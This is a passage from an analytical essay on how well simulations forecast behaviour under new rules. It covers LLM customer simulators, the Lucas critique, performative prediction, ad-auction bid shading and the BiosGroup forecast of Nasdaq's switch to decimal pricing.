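The simulator mostly turned people who were losing interest into people thinking it over. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked "How much?" The simulator didn't create false purchases, since 4.3% of non-buyers' messages were at the deciding stage in both the real and simulated versions.

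Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, stall or not answer. This instruction cut the shortfall in resistance among non-buyers from 11.6 percentage points to 1.7. But it also made simulated buyers too reluctant, so the difference between the two groups' errors hardly changed. The errors below are in steps on the five-stage scale.

| | Error for non-buyers | Error for buyers | Difference |
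|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | +0.396 | +0.092 | 0.304 |
| Told it could lose interest | +0.098 | −0.187 | 0.285 |

Chen concludes that the simulator learned that customers lose interest, but not which ones do. But even a perfect simulator could show this pattern. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far. Fifty now write "busy", which scores 0, and never buy. The other fifty ask the price, which scores 3, and later pay. A perfect simulator can't predict who will buy from identical conversations, so it produces each message half the time for every customer, with an average score of 1.5. Its average error is +1.5 for non-buyers and −1.5 for buyers, a difference of 3, although it reproduces the population's mix of messages exactly.

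For a population forecast, the average error across all customers matters more, and it would be zero for a perfect simulator. If buyers are weighted at 28%, their share of the full set of conversations, the average error is +0.31 with the standard prompt and +0.02 with the instruction. So the simulated customers were too interested on average under the standard prompt, and the instruction corrected most of that. But a correct average doesn't show that simulated customers would respond correctly to a new sales method.

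The method also can't detect a customer who stops replying, because it compares messages only at points where the real customer sent one. No person checked the stages that the language model assigned, but Chen repeated the scoring with a model from a different family, and the difference between the groups was slightly larger.

A 2026 study by Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, which Chen describes, supports part of the finding. In a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks, the simulators were too cooperative, which made the AI agents under test look more successful than they were. But the people were playing assigned roles, so the study can't show whether the errors are larger for customers who decide not to buy. Chen acknowledges that this part of the finding comes from a single service and still needs replication.

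### Ranking options and predicting sizes

Chen's data also show that a simulator can get the order of effects right but their sizes wrong. For the standard prompt, the table gives the share of customers' messages at the considering stage after each kind of move by the sales agent.

| Sales agent's move | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |
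| Answer to an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Reassurance | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| Building rapport | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |

The six moves rank in the same order in both columns, but a pitch beats a push by 4 points with real customers and by 23 with simulated ones. A company weighing extra interest against the annoyance that pitches cause would need to know which margin was right. The matching order is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the sales agent may have pitched mostly to people who already seemed interested, and the simulator could detect that interest from the same conversation.

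The size of a simulated effect can also depend on which language model simulates the users. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents browse films from five recommenders, using three language models in turn. The recommenders' order by click rate was the same with all three models, but agents clicked on 9% of random recommendations with GPT-4o-mini and on 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study's "real-world" results are accuracy scores of the kind that engineers calculate from old ratings, so they can't show which click rate is closer to that of real users on a live site.

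In the news simulation, even the order of the interventions may be wrong. If agents pay too much attention to the top of the feed, the simulation will overstate the effect of upranking but not of the others. The order can also depend on the measure. Li and colleagues showed agents two news stories as if celebrities had posted them. Agents engaged with news slightly less often than when they saw four ordinary stories (0.347 times per step against 0.363), but news made up more of their total activity (15.0% against 12.0%). The prompt had told agents that they might see posts from famous celebrities, which could have drawn their attention to these posts.

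In all three comparisons, the researchers ran their simulations after the real events. The food platform had finished its tests, the YouTube experiment had been published in 2024, and Chen's customers had already paid or not. Even if the simulators had no access to the results, anyone who knows them can unintentionally keep adjusting a prompt or a measure until the match looks good. The live use of ContextSim's settings is a partial exception, because they came from the simulator before anyone saw how they performed, but the researchers report no advance forecast of how large the gain would be.

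As a stronger test, Li and colleagues recommend making a prediction with the simulation before running the experiment on people. In their simulation, putting celebrities' names on the same two stories raised engagement with news by about half. This result could serve as such a prediction, because they know of no comparable experiment on people.

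## How real participants adapt to new rules

A forecast made before an experiment can still fail if the simulated participants have habits that real people had only under the old rules. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the equations governments used to compare policies described how people had behaved under past policies. People base their choices partly on the policy they face, so a new policy changes the relationships that the equations use to predict its effects. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

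The standard example is the link between inflation and jobs. For years, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But the link held partly because prices had risen faster than workers and firms expected. Once they expected high inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared.

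An equation fitted to old data describes $b(m)$, so a forecaster can't simply use it in place of $b(m')$. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what they can do, which a new policy may leave unchanged, and to work out their behaviour again for each policy. The critique doesn't establish how much behaviour will change. People may not notice a new rule, or may find that responding isn't worth the trouble.

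### Honest and exaggerated titles

A hypothetical video platform illustrates the difference between fitting a model to a habit and modelling the reason for it. Honest titles get 0.10 clicks per showing, and each click gives the viewer 0.8 units of satisfaction. Exaggerated titles get 0.15 clicks per showing, but each click gives only 0.4 units. At first, 10% of titles are exaggerated and the platform shows every title equally often. It then starts showing each title in proportion to its click rate.

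| | Exaggerated titles, share of supply | Exaggerated titles, share of showings | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Satisfaction per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 10% | 10% | 105 | 78 |
| New ranking, same titles | 10% | 14% | 107 | 77 |
| New ranking, creators respond | 80% | 86% | 143 | 63 |

If creators keep the same titles, the new ranking raises clicks by 2% and lowers satisfaction by 1%. A small A/B test would show roughly this effect, and many companies would launch the new ranking. If creators then respond by exaggerating more titles, until 80% are exaggerated, clicks end up 36% higher than under the old ranking and satisfaction 19% lower.

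Creators respond to the new ranking because it gives exaggerated titles more showings, on top of the extra clicks they get per showing. Suppose each title gets 1,000 showings on average. Under the old ranking, an exaggerated title got 150 clicks instead of 100, a gain of 50. Under the new one, it gets 214 instead of 95 while few other titles are exaggerated, a gain of 119. The gain shrinks to 89 once 80% of titles are exaggerated, because they then compete mostly with each other.

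Exaggerating also makes a creator's viewers trust them less, and creators differ in how many extra clicks would make up for that. The share of exaggerated titles settles at 80% if exactly 80% of creators would exaggerate for 89 extra clicks. But a simulator's builder can learn from the old ranking's logs only that 10% would do it for 50. If the other 90% would need more than 119, the share would stay at 10%. A simulator with the fixed rule "10% of titles are exaggerated" contains the kind of habit that Lucas warned about. A simulator in which creators weigh clicks against trust follows his remedy, but its builder still has to find out how many clicks would make up for lost trust among creators who have not yet had enough reason to exaggerate.

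A recommender that keeps learning can show viewers more exaggerated titles even if no creator changes anything. Suppose the platform divides up showings by the total clicks each title got in the previous round. Exaggerated titles then rise from 10% of showings to 14%, 20% and 27%, and to 86% after ten rounds. Someone who looked only at what viewers saw could mistake this for a response by creators. To tell the two apart, the platform would need to count how many exaggerated titles creators were making.

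### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines it as prediction that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result when someone puts a model with parameters $\theta$ into use. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a case $Z$, the best model overall, called the performative optimum, minimises

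$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

This is hard to do, because $\theta$ changes the data as well as the predictions. Companies usually retrain on whatever data the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use creates returns the same model. It is then the best available model for that data.

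Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A person has a feature $x$ equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts that an event will happen to them with probability $\frac12 + \theta x$, while the true probability is $\frac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)x$. Here $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction pushes the outcome in its own direction. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, a model with $\theta = 0.2$ predicts 70% for people with $x = 1$, but using it raises the true probability to 74%. Retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$, where the model predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time.

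The performative optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.33. This model is overconfident, because it predicts 83% and the event happens only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 compared with 0.188), because the more extreme prediction has made people more predictable. Neither definition accounts for whether the change was good for them.

Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. According to the review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), it converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how far the data move when the model changes a little, $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the training error curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ is an upper bound on how fast the error's slope changes. Convergence is easiest to guarantee when people react weakly to the model, because $\varepsilon$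 is then small.

The theory also assumes that $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same over time, so that a company that used the same model at two different dates would get the same data both times. That is doubtful for strategic participants. If Facebook had gone back to its 2017 ranking in 2019, party press officers would still have known which attacks drew comments. Applying the theory also requires knowing $\mathcal{D}$. In their experiment, Perdomo and colleagues took the starting data from a real dataset but had to model how people would respond.

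### Four kinds of adaptation

For a simulator's builder it matters what form the response takes, because each form needs a different part of the model to be right. Creators on the invented platform could respond in four ways:

- Adjusting a known strategy. A creator who already exaggerates some titles exaggerates more of them. The simulator needs a parameter that depends on the rules.
- Inventing a new strategy. A creator cuts one video into five, each ending on a cliffhanger. The simulator needs agents that can come up with actions its builder didn't list.
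- Entering or leaving. An honest creator gives up when each title's clicks fall from 100 to 71, or a company that mass-produces exaggerated videos moves in. The simulator needs a population that can change.
- Acting outside the modelled channel. A creator buys clicks from fake accounts, or persuades a newspaper to criticise the platform. A simulator that contains only titles and clicks can't show this at all.

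Even agents that learn can adapt only with the actions their designers give them. The learning bots in Facebook's WW could try new combinations of actions, but Ahlgren and colleagues explain that a control layer determines which actions and observations a bot has. A bot could not, for example, complain to a politician unless an engineer had added that action.

### Publishers and parties after Facebook's change

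After the 2018 ranking change, participants adjusted, left and acted outside the channel. The Polish party that said it had moved to 80% negative posts was adjusting its existing mix. Publishers lost readers at once. Hagey and Horwitz report that traffic in the first half of 2018 was down from the previous six months by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a local-news forum whose main source of visitors was Facebook. Much of that fall probably came directly from the new ranking, which gave publishers less reach. The publishers' response came afterwards, when more than a dozen publishing executives said the change had finally convinced them that they couldn't rely on Facebook for traffic.

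Participants also responded outside the feed. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform, and in June 2018 senior Republicans met Facebook executives to complain about the new ranking. A simulator of posts and comments would have missed both responses, and the policy changes arguably matter more than changes in tone.

The size of these responses is much harder to estimate, because Facebook changed the feed for everyone and left no natural comparison group. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the Catalan crisis of autumn 2017, which could explain the rise by itself. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of American party pages in which Republican groups gained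 even though Democratic ones posted more often. That suggests a change in what the feed rewarded, but the researchers said they couldn't establish its cause without seeing the algorithm.

### Creators and the price of a longer video

Changes to how platforms pay creators provide better evidence, because researchers can compare people who had more and less to gain. On YouTube, a video shorter than ten minutes could contain one advertising break, while a longer one could contain any number. Few creators knew this until November 2015, when YouTube launched an editing tool that made the option obvious. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) studied about 1.3 million videos by nearly 16,000 German YouTubers whose videos had typically been under ten minutes. Among those who carried ads, the distribution of video lengths was smooth around ten minutes before the tool appeared.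 Afterwards, video lengths bunched just above ten minutes, especially for YouTubers whose videos had already been close to that length.

Creators also changed their subjects. Kerkhof counted a video as mainstream if it had one of the top 1% of keywords by views in its category that month. Gaining the option of more ad breaks cut the probability of making a mainstream video by 20 percentage points, about half its usual level. Greedier creators might both lengthen their videos and choose different topics, so she isolated the effect of the ads using how close a creator's videos had been to ten minutes before the tool existed. This works if closeness affected topics only through the extra ads. Some subjects may suit longer videos better, which could break that assumption, though Kerkhof found no evidence for explanations other than competition.

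She argues that ads put viewers off. If someone makes the same videos as everyone else but adds more ads, viewers can go elsewhere, so creators do better to find a niche first. An earlier study by Monic Sun and Feng Zhu found the opposite on a Chinese blogging platform that began sharing advertising revenue, where bloggers moved towards popular topics. The ads there didn't interrupt readers, so bloggers had no such reason to avoid competition. A simulator in which creators seek the largest audience whenever money is at stake would get the Chinese case right but predict the wrong direction for YouTube.

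More views didn't mean happier viewers either. Videos with more ad breaks got more views, but fewer likes relative to those views.

Many creators changed very little. Of the roughly 10,600 advertising YouTubers whom Kerkhof compared, only 24% raised their share of videos between ten and fourteen minutes by at least five percentage points. On 3 May 2023, TikTok began a programme that paid eligible creators for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compares random samples of 10,000 American videos from before and after that date, and finds that the number of longer videos rose from 39 to 103, which left about 99% still under a minute. The researchers call this evidence correlational, since other things may also have changed. A simulator would have missed the response if it modelled only the typical user, and would have greatly overstated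 it if it assumed that everybody pursued the reward.

### Bidders after a change of auction

Online advertising exchanges provide the clearest evidence of how long adaptation takes. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the ad space within milliseconds. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the ad is worth to them. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders should bid less than the ad is worth to them, which is called bid shading.

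Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the average price is 0.50. If the exchange switches to first-price and nobody changes their bids, the average price rises to 0.75, a mechanical effect of +50%. In equilibrium, each bidder offers two-thirds of its value, and this behavioural response brings the average price back to 0.50, cancelling the whole mechanical effect. The revenue equivalence theorem shows that this happens under certain conditions, one of which is that all bidders' values come from the same distribution.

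*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing four groups of publishers that switched auction formats at different dates on the exchange Xandr with publishers that hadn't switched. The table combines the paper's estimates of the price jump with simple averages for the 30 days before and after each switch.

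| Switch to first-price | Rise in price just after the switch | Was the rise still clear after 60 days? | Ads sold per day | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 73% | Yes | +4% | +45% |
| September 2019 | 34% | No | −43% | −31% |
| April 2020 | 41% | No | −30% | −16% |
| June 2020 | 63% | No | −20% | +44% |

In the last three cases, the extra revenue per ad faded within 30 to 60 days. Goke and colleagues conclude that bidders shaded too little at first and then learned. Publishers had told the bidding companies about the switch, and every bid request included the type of auction, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the delay. Bidders that used the exchange's own bidding software generally overpaid less than the others. In a separate study of a single publisher, Alcobendas and Zeithammer still found too little shading for about half of the ads after three months.

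The exact pattern is somewhat uncertain. A second method, using a closer comparison group, showed no statistically clear jump for June 2020, when only one publisher switched, and gave mixed results for the two switches before it. The 2017 rise may have lasted because first-price auctions were still unfamiliar, but it also occurred at a different company, whose advertising space was much cheaper.

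Some bidders may also have bought less or gone elsewhere, which the price alone wouldn't show. The last two columns show that publishers sold fewer ads after the three later switches, and in two cases their total revenue fell although each ad sold for more. These are raw comparisons, though, and two of the comparison groups also sold fewer ads or earned less at some of these times. The researchers had no record of unsold space, so they couldn't test whether revenue per available space stayed the same. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), which studies the same change with simulated bidders that learn, notes that some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after switching.

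A publisher that judged the new auction by its first week would have expected the higher prices to last. A simulator with fixed bids would have produced the same wrong forecast. An equilibrium calculation could have predicted the later price but not the weeks of higher prices before it. For a publisher planning a yearly budget, the equilibrium forecast would have been more useful.

### Models in which creators choose their content

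Theorists have applied the same equilibrium reasoning to creators. In the exposure game of Hron and colleagues, described earlier, creators choose what an item is about and sometimes specialise. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), Meena Jagadeesan, Nikhil Garg and Jacob Steinhardt also let creators choose how much to spend on quality.

An item in their model is a list of numbers $p$, such as how much good comedy and how much good sport it contains. A user with tastes $u$ values it at $\langle u, p\rangle$, the sum of each taste multiplied by the matching amount. The platform shows each user the item they value most. A creator's profit is

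$$\text{number of users won} - \lVert p\rVert^{\beta},$$

where $\lVert p\rVert$ is the overall size of the item and $\beta$ sets how steeply costs rise. With $\beta = 2$, doubling everything in an item quadruples its cost.

If there are two equally large groups of users whose tastes are at an angle $\phi$ to each other, creators specialise once $\beta$ exceeds

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{2}{1-\cos\phi}.$$

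When the groups' tastes have nothing in common, $\phi$ is 90 degrees and $\beta^*$ is 2. Creators then make items for one group or the other once doubling quality more than quadruples the cost. If the tastes overlap and $\phi$ is 60 degrees, $\beta^*$ is 4, and creators make the same mix for both groups until doubling quality costs more than 16 times as much. Specialising also reduces competition, so creators may keep some of the profit they would otherwise compete away.

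In this model, no creator settles on a single item, because a rival could then win that creator's users with a slightly better one. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities over items, so a platform could use it to forecast the range of content but not what any particular creator will make.

Kerkhof's YouTubers did specialise when they stood to earn more, as these models might suggest, but her explanation depends on viewers disliking ads, which neither model includes. Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that the platform shows people what they value most, so their model can't represent a title that attracts clicks and then disappoints, or predict the drop in satisfaction on the invented platform. To predict that drop, a model needs one quantity for what wins exposure and another for what viewers get from it.

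Both models describe the equilibrium creators reach if each responds well to the others. Professional bidders with automated software took weeks to reach equilibrium in a much simpler game, and many YouTubers hardly changed their behavior. Researchers can also compute equilibria from simulations of more complicated systems, without formulas like the one above.

### Learning traders in a simulated market

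Another approach is to simulate agents that learn their own response to the new rules. Van Oort and colleagues asked whether such agents make a simulated stock market more realistic. Real trading strategies stop working within months, so a realistic population should keep changing its strategies.

The researchers trained one trader by reinforcement learning and placed it among 29 Zero Intelligence Plus traders, which can adjust only their profit margins. Training is unstable when many agents learn at once, because each agent's best strategy changes as the others change, so they used a single learner. This design leaves out participants who adapt to each other's adaptation, which a forecast of a population's response most needs to include.

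To measure realism, the researchers first checked tests for eight stylised facts on the prices of 30 American shares. They dropped two facts that appeared in fewer than half of the shares and kept six, including volatility clustering, the tendency of large price moves to follow other large moves. They then simulated five trading days 30 times for each version of the market. The averages in the results of Van Oort and colleagues are for versions without the learning trader:

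| Version | Stylised facts reproduced, out of six |
|---|---|
| One exchange, simple traders | 4.03 |
| Sixteen exchanges, simple traders and one that exploits price differences between exchanges | 4.10 |
| Sixteen exchanges, simple traders only | 4.26 |

The differences between these versions could easily be due to chance. According to the abstract, detailed exchanges and adaptive agents together produce more realistic data, but the results section has no score for the learning trader, so it doesn't support the claim that learning helped.

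The test may also not be sensitive enough to detect a benefit. Going from one exchange to sixteen raised the number of trades roughly tenfold but hardly changed the score. Two of the six stylised facts appeared in every run, whichever traders took part. If simple traders already produce most of the stylised facts, a learning trader has little room to improve the score, even if it would respond far more realistically to a new fee.

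*Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (2023) describes a simulator in which all the traders learn to forecast and trade by reinforcement learning. The paper calibrates the simulator to the daily prices and volumes of 642 London shares from 2007 to 2018 and uses it to study a change in exchange rules. The simulated traders can adapt to each other, but daily records from before a change provide little evidence on whether they adapt as real firms would.

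### Outcomes that depend little on individual strategy

Defenders of simple simulators can reply that a forecast often needs only an aggregate, and some aggregates are much the same however individuals behave. Gode and Sunder's random traders captured nearly all the gains from trade. Prices in three of the four advertising auctions returned close to their old level, although Goke and colleagues point out that the bidders didn't meet the usual conditions of the revenue equivalence theorem.

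Hardt (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that whatever a model predicts has at least a small part that the model doesn't influence, such as an item's intrinsic quality. He proves that retraining with a suitable penalty on large parameters then converges to the direction of this stable signal, however strongly the model influences the rest. The condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ is therefore not always necessary for retraining to settle. But the stable signal is part of whatever the company chose to predict. If the company predicts clicks, and people click on exaggerated titles regardless of the ranking, retraining can settle on a model that favours exaggeration.

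The reply holds when something other than strategy limits the outcome. In Gode and Sunder's market, the rule against losses and the order in which bids and offers meet largely determined the outcome. In an advertising auction, competition between bidders pushes the price back. On the invented video platform, how long people watch fixes the number of showings, so creators can compete for showings without changing the total.

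Limits can be useful even when they leave some room for strategy. However creators mix the two kinds of title, satisfaction per 1,000 showings must lie between 60 and 80, so it can fall by at most 23% from its starting level of 78. The platform could calculate that worst case without knowing how much creators value trust, and then decide whether to accept the risk.

The reply is weaker when the platform cares about who gains, because money can shift from careless bidders to careful ones while the average price stays the same. It is also weaker over short periods, as the weeks of high auction prices show. A limit calculated from known strategies holds only until someone invents a new one. If a creator found a title that got 0.20 clicks per showing and gave viewers 0.1 units of satisfaction per click, the lowest possible satisfaction would drop from 60 to 20.

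## The Nasdaq forecast of decimal pricing

The Nasdaq model of the late 1990s let its simulated dealers discover strategies that nobody had tried. Its builders used it to forecast the effects of the 2001 change to decimal pricing. Unlike the comparisons with past experiments described earlier, this forecast was made before the event and concerned professional traders with a lot of money at stake.

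The rule set the tick size, the smallest step between two prices. Nasdaq cut its tick from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth (6.25 cents) in 1997. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, ordered exchanges to price shares in decimals. Nasdaq began moving to a one-cent tick on 12 March 2001 and finished on 9 April.

Almost all the effect of decimal pricing had to come from changes in traders' behaviour. If everyone had kept quoting the old prices, rounded to the nearest cent, the market would have worked much as before. A simulator whose dealers never changed their quotes would therefore have forecast almost no effect.

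### Why Nasdaq hired BiosGroup

Rothfeder recounts in *Case Study* that Nasdaq's president, Alfred Berkeley, was first worried about the dot-com boom. In 1998 he saw share prices rising faster than companies' earnings and doubted that ordinary statistics could explain it. Nasdaq's chairman suggested BiosGroup, a consultancy in Santa Fe. The project ran for nearly three years but never gave Berkeley the way to restrain the boom that he had wanted. It came to focus mainly on tick size, which mattered a great deal to Nasdaq's market makers because a smaller tick would let competitors narrow the spread they earned their money from.

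### How the model worked

The model contained a single stock, whose true value moved at random. Each investor received an inexact estimate of that value. The investors included fundamental and momentum traders like those described earlier. Market makers learned from the orders they received and had to set quotes that earned a profit.

BiosGroup fitted the model using Nasdaq's audit trail, which identifies the market maker behind each trade. The team first adjusted the simulation until its prices, volumes and trade sizes had realistic distributions. It then tried to reproduce the behaviour of individual market makers from their past quotes and trades. Outkin, a member of the team, reports a precision of 60–70% for some fairly simple strategies. Platt and Gebbie, who had only a price series, could not even recover the number of traders in their models. An audit trail removes much of that uncertainty,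 but it records only how market makers behaved under the old tick size.

The team therefore gave some agents fixed strategies and let others find their own. Some market makers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a score for each action in each situation. After trying an action, the agent raises or lowers its score according to the profit that follows. A market maker trained with a one-cent tick could learn when to beat a rival's quote by one cent, which was impossible with a tick of a sixteenth of a dollar. The model also had an evolutionary selection rule that determined what kind of strategy would enter the market after a trader went bankrupt.

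One learning market maker, which adjusted its spread, was the most profitable dealer in many of the simulations that Outkin described in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (2019). It did less well when prices were very volatile or when it faced tough "parasites", traders who slightly undercut the best quote while supplying few shares.

### Six predictions

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, explains such undercutting in *Securities Markets* (2005). Suppose a pension fund offers to buy 15,000 shares at $10.00. Another trader bids $10.01 for 100 shares and buys from the next seller, while the fund keeps waiting. If the price then looks likely to fall, the trader can sell the 100 shares to the fund at $10.00 and lose only $1. With the old tick, the trader would have had to bid $10.0625 and risk $6.25. A smaller tick makes this strategy, known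 as stepping ahead, much cheaper.

Outkin's summary of the project lists six main predictions. The table gives the verdict that he reached on each.

| Prediction for the one-cent tick | Outkin's verdict |
|---|---|
| Price discovery, the process by which a market finds the right price, will get worse | "Strong, albeit indirect" evidence in favour |
| Trading volume will rise, by perhaps 15% to 600% | None given |
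| Effects on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Supported: not every type of investor gained |
| Market makers' strategies will shift abruptly | Unambiguously supported |
| Spreads may cluster more at certain sizes | Supported: quotes clustered after the change |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | Supported: more stepping ahead, and later the growth of high-frequency trading |

In his 2019 talk, Outkin counted five of the six predictions as correct. The incorrect one was presumably the prediction about volume, since it is the only one the earlier summary does not assess.

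### Parasites and dealers

The forecast about parasites has the strongest independent support. Nasdaq's own study found that the average number of shares displayed at the best prices fell from 13,974 to 4,539. Part of that fall was mechanical, because traders now spread their orders over more prices. But institutional investors told GAO that they had become reluctant to show large orders for fear that others would step ahead of them, and an SEC official said that stepping ahead had increased.

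The forecast didn't require a simulation, however. GAO notes that a prominent academic predicted the same problem in 1997 by reasoning that a smaller tick would make it cheaper to step ahead of other traders' orders.

BiosGroup's prediction about market makers' strategies drew on trading records from 1997, which showed a sudden shift in dealers' behaviour when the tick fell to a sixteenth. After the 2001 change, more than three-quarters of traders who answered a survey said that decimals had led them to change their strategies, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Decimalization Impacts Trading Strategies*. Many market makers also stopped trading for their own profit and began matching customers' orders for a commission.

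This evidence shows that strategies changed, but not that they changed abruptly. GAO's figures suggest that at least one response took years. The number of Nasdaq market makers fell each year, from 491 in 2000 to 459, 384, 316 and then 258 in 2004.

### Volume, wealth and clustering

The volume forecast was wrong even though its range was very wide. Nasdaq told the SEC in June 2001 that volume had risen by 1% and the number of trades by about 5%, according to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001). According to GAO's figures, average daily volume rose 10%, from 1.75 billion shares in 2000 to 1.92 billion in 2001, then fell to 1.81 billion by 2004.

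The end of the dot-com boom may have hidden some of the effect of decimal pricing. Volume had grown by 64% between 1999 and 2000 with no change in tick size, so a year-to-year comparison can't isolate that effect. The result also depends on whether one counts shares or trades. Institutions began splitting large orders into small ones, and dividing daily volume by average trade size suggests that the number of trades per day rose by about half between 2000 and 2004. That increase would fall within the forecast range, but "volume" normally means shares.

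Investors' average wealth may have fallen in the simulation, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This result is compatible with almost any outcome, including a moderate gain. In practice, most investors seem to have paid less to trade. GAO compared 300 Nasdaq shares before and after the change to decimal pricing and found that the average quoted spread fell from 17.0 to 5.4 cents. The effect on large investors is harder to judge because a big order moves the price as it trades. In one firm's data, their total costs on Nasdaq fell from 25.7 to 14.4 cents a share over two years, even though their commissions rose.

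Of the 23 institutions GAO interviewed, 15 reported lower costs and three reported higher ones. One academic study found that mutual funds' costs had risen, but this was an inference from the funds' returns, which could have been poor for other reasons. GAO also cautions that falling share prices and electronic trading probably helped to reduce costs. Dealers were the clearest losers, as securities firms' revenue from making markets in Nasdaq shares fell from $9.0 billion in 2000 to $2.5 billion in 2004.

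In 1994 two economists pointed out that Nasdaq dealers avoided certain quotes, which led to accusations of collusion and an SEC investigation. In BiosGroup's simulation, some spreads occurred much more often than others even though the dealers had no way to collude. This showed that such clustering alone doesn't prove collusion.

The prediction is harder to check as a forecast. It was that clustering in spreads would become more frequent, but Outkin cites Nasdaq's report of clustering in quotes after the change. Testing the prediction would require comparing spreads before and after the change, using a measure that accounts for there being about six times as many possible prices. GAO also mentions that people like round numbers, which is a simpler reason for quotes to cluster.

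### Did prices become less accurate?

The prediction about price discovery matters most, because it gave regulators a reason to keep the larger tick. In the simulation, the team measured price discovery by

$$\text{SD}(P_t - V_t),$$

the standard deviation of the gap between the market price $P_t$ and the true value $V_t$. When there were many parasites, the gap grew as the tick shrank.

Nobody can calculate this for a real share, because nobody knows its true value. Researchers have to look for signs that prices are wrong:

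- Reversals. If undercutting or a shortage of orders pushes a price away from its value, the price should soon move back.
- Predictable returns. If a burst of buying helps predict the price a few minutes later, the market has been slow to absorb the information behind it.
- Departures from a random walk. If prices respond only to fresh news, the variance of one-hour returns should be about twice that of half-hour returns.

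All three signs are evidence against the forecast. *Trade Execution Costs and Market Quality after Decimalization* (Bessembinder, 2003) found no systematic reversals within the day on either Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. *Liquidity and market efficiency* (Chordia, Roll and Subrahmanyam, 2008) found that order flow predicted returns less well as the tick size fell, and that prices were closest to a random walk after decimal pricing began.

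*Liquidity and market efficiency* (Chung and Hrazdil, 2010) applied the same test of predictability to every Nasdaq company. After controlling for liquidity and news, it found that prices became more accurate only with the move from sixteenths to decimals, the change BiosGroup had expected to do harm. The results varied with company size and trading frequency, so prices may not have improved for every company.

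Comparisons over time can't rule out other causes, such as faster computers or the end of the boom. But the SEC later ran a randomised trial of the opposite change, raising the tick to five cents. *The Real Costs of Natural Experiments* (Song and Yao, 2017) found that the larger tick made prices less accurate, so the forecast was probably wrong by the measure BiosGroup used in its simulation.

Outkin could defend his verdict by defining price discovery more broadly. His talk also describes it as the market's "ability to generate useful information", and traders did see less information because displayed orders fell. That is a real drawback, but prices can still become more accurate when traders see less.

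One likely reason for the error is that the harm depended on the number of parasites. The team's chart compares simulations with few and many parasites, so it shows how parasites would affect prices but not how many there would be. Real investors also avoided parasites by splitting up their orders, disguising them with software, and trading large blocks on private networks where nobody could step ahead of them.

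Narrower spreads probably helped too. Suppose the midpoint between the best quotes is $10.00 and an investor thinks the share is worth $10.05. With the average Nasdaq spread before the change, buying costs about $10.08, so the investor does nothing and the price stays too low. With the average spread afterwards, buying costs about $10.03, so the investor places an order, which helps push the price up. Chordia and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for their results. BiosGroup's fundamental investors also compared prices with values, so this effect could arise in the model, but the parasites apparently outweighed it.

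### How much the case proves

The team cannot have adjusted the simulation to fit the outcome, because they presented results from it in March 2000, a year before the change. Darley and Outkin (2007) went through the predictions one by one in *Validation*, but they were judging their own work. Their main evidence was Nasdaq's study of June 2001, which covered only the first weeks of the new tick size. By later, independent evidence, the forecast about parasites was right and the one about strategies was at least partly right. The other four were wrong, untested or too vague to count.

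The wording of the six predictions made them easier to fulfill. In three, the claim is only that something "may" happen, and none of the six has a date. Only the volume forecast includes numbers, and it is the one that Outkin doesn't claim as a success.

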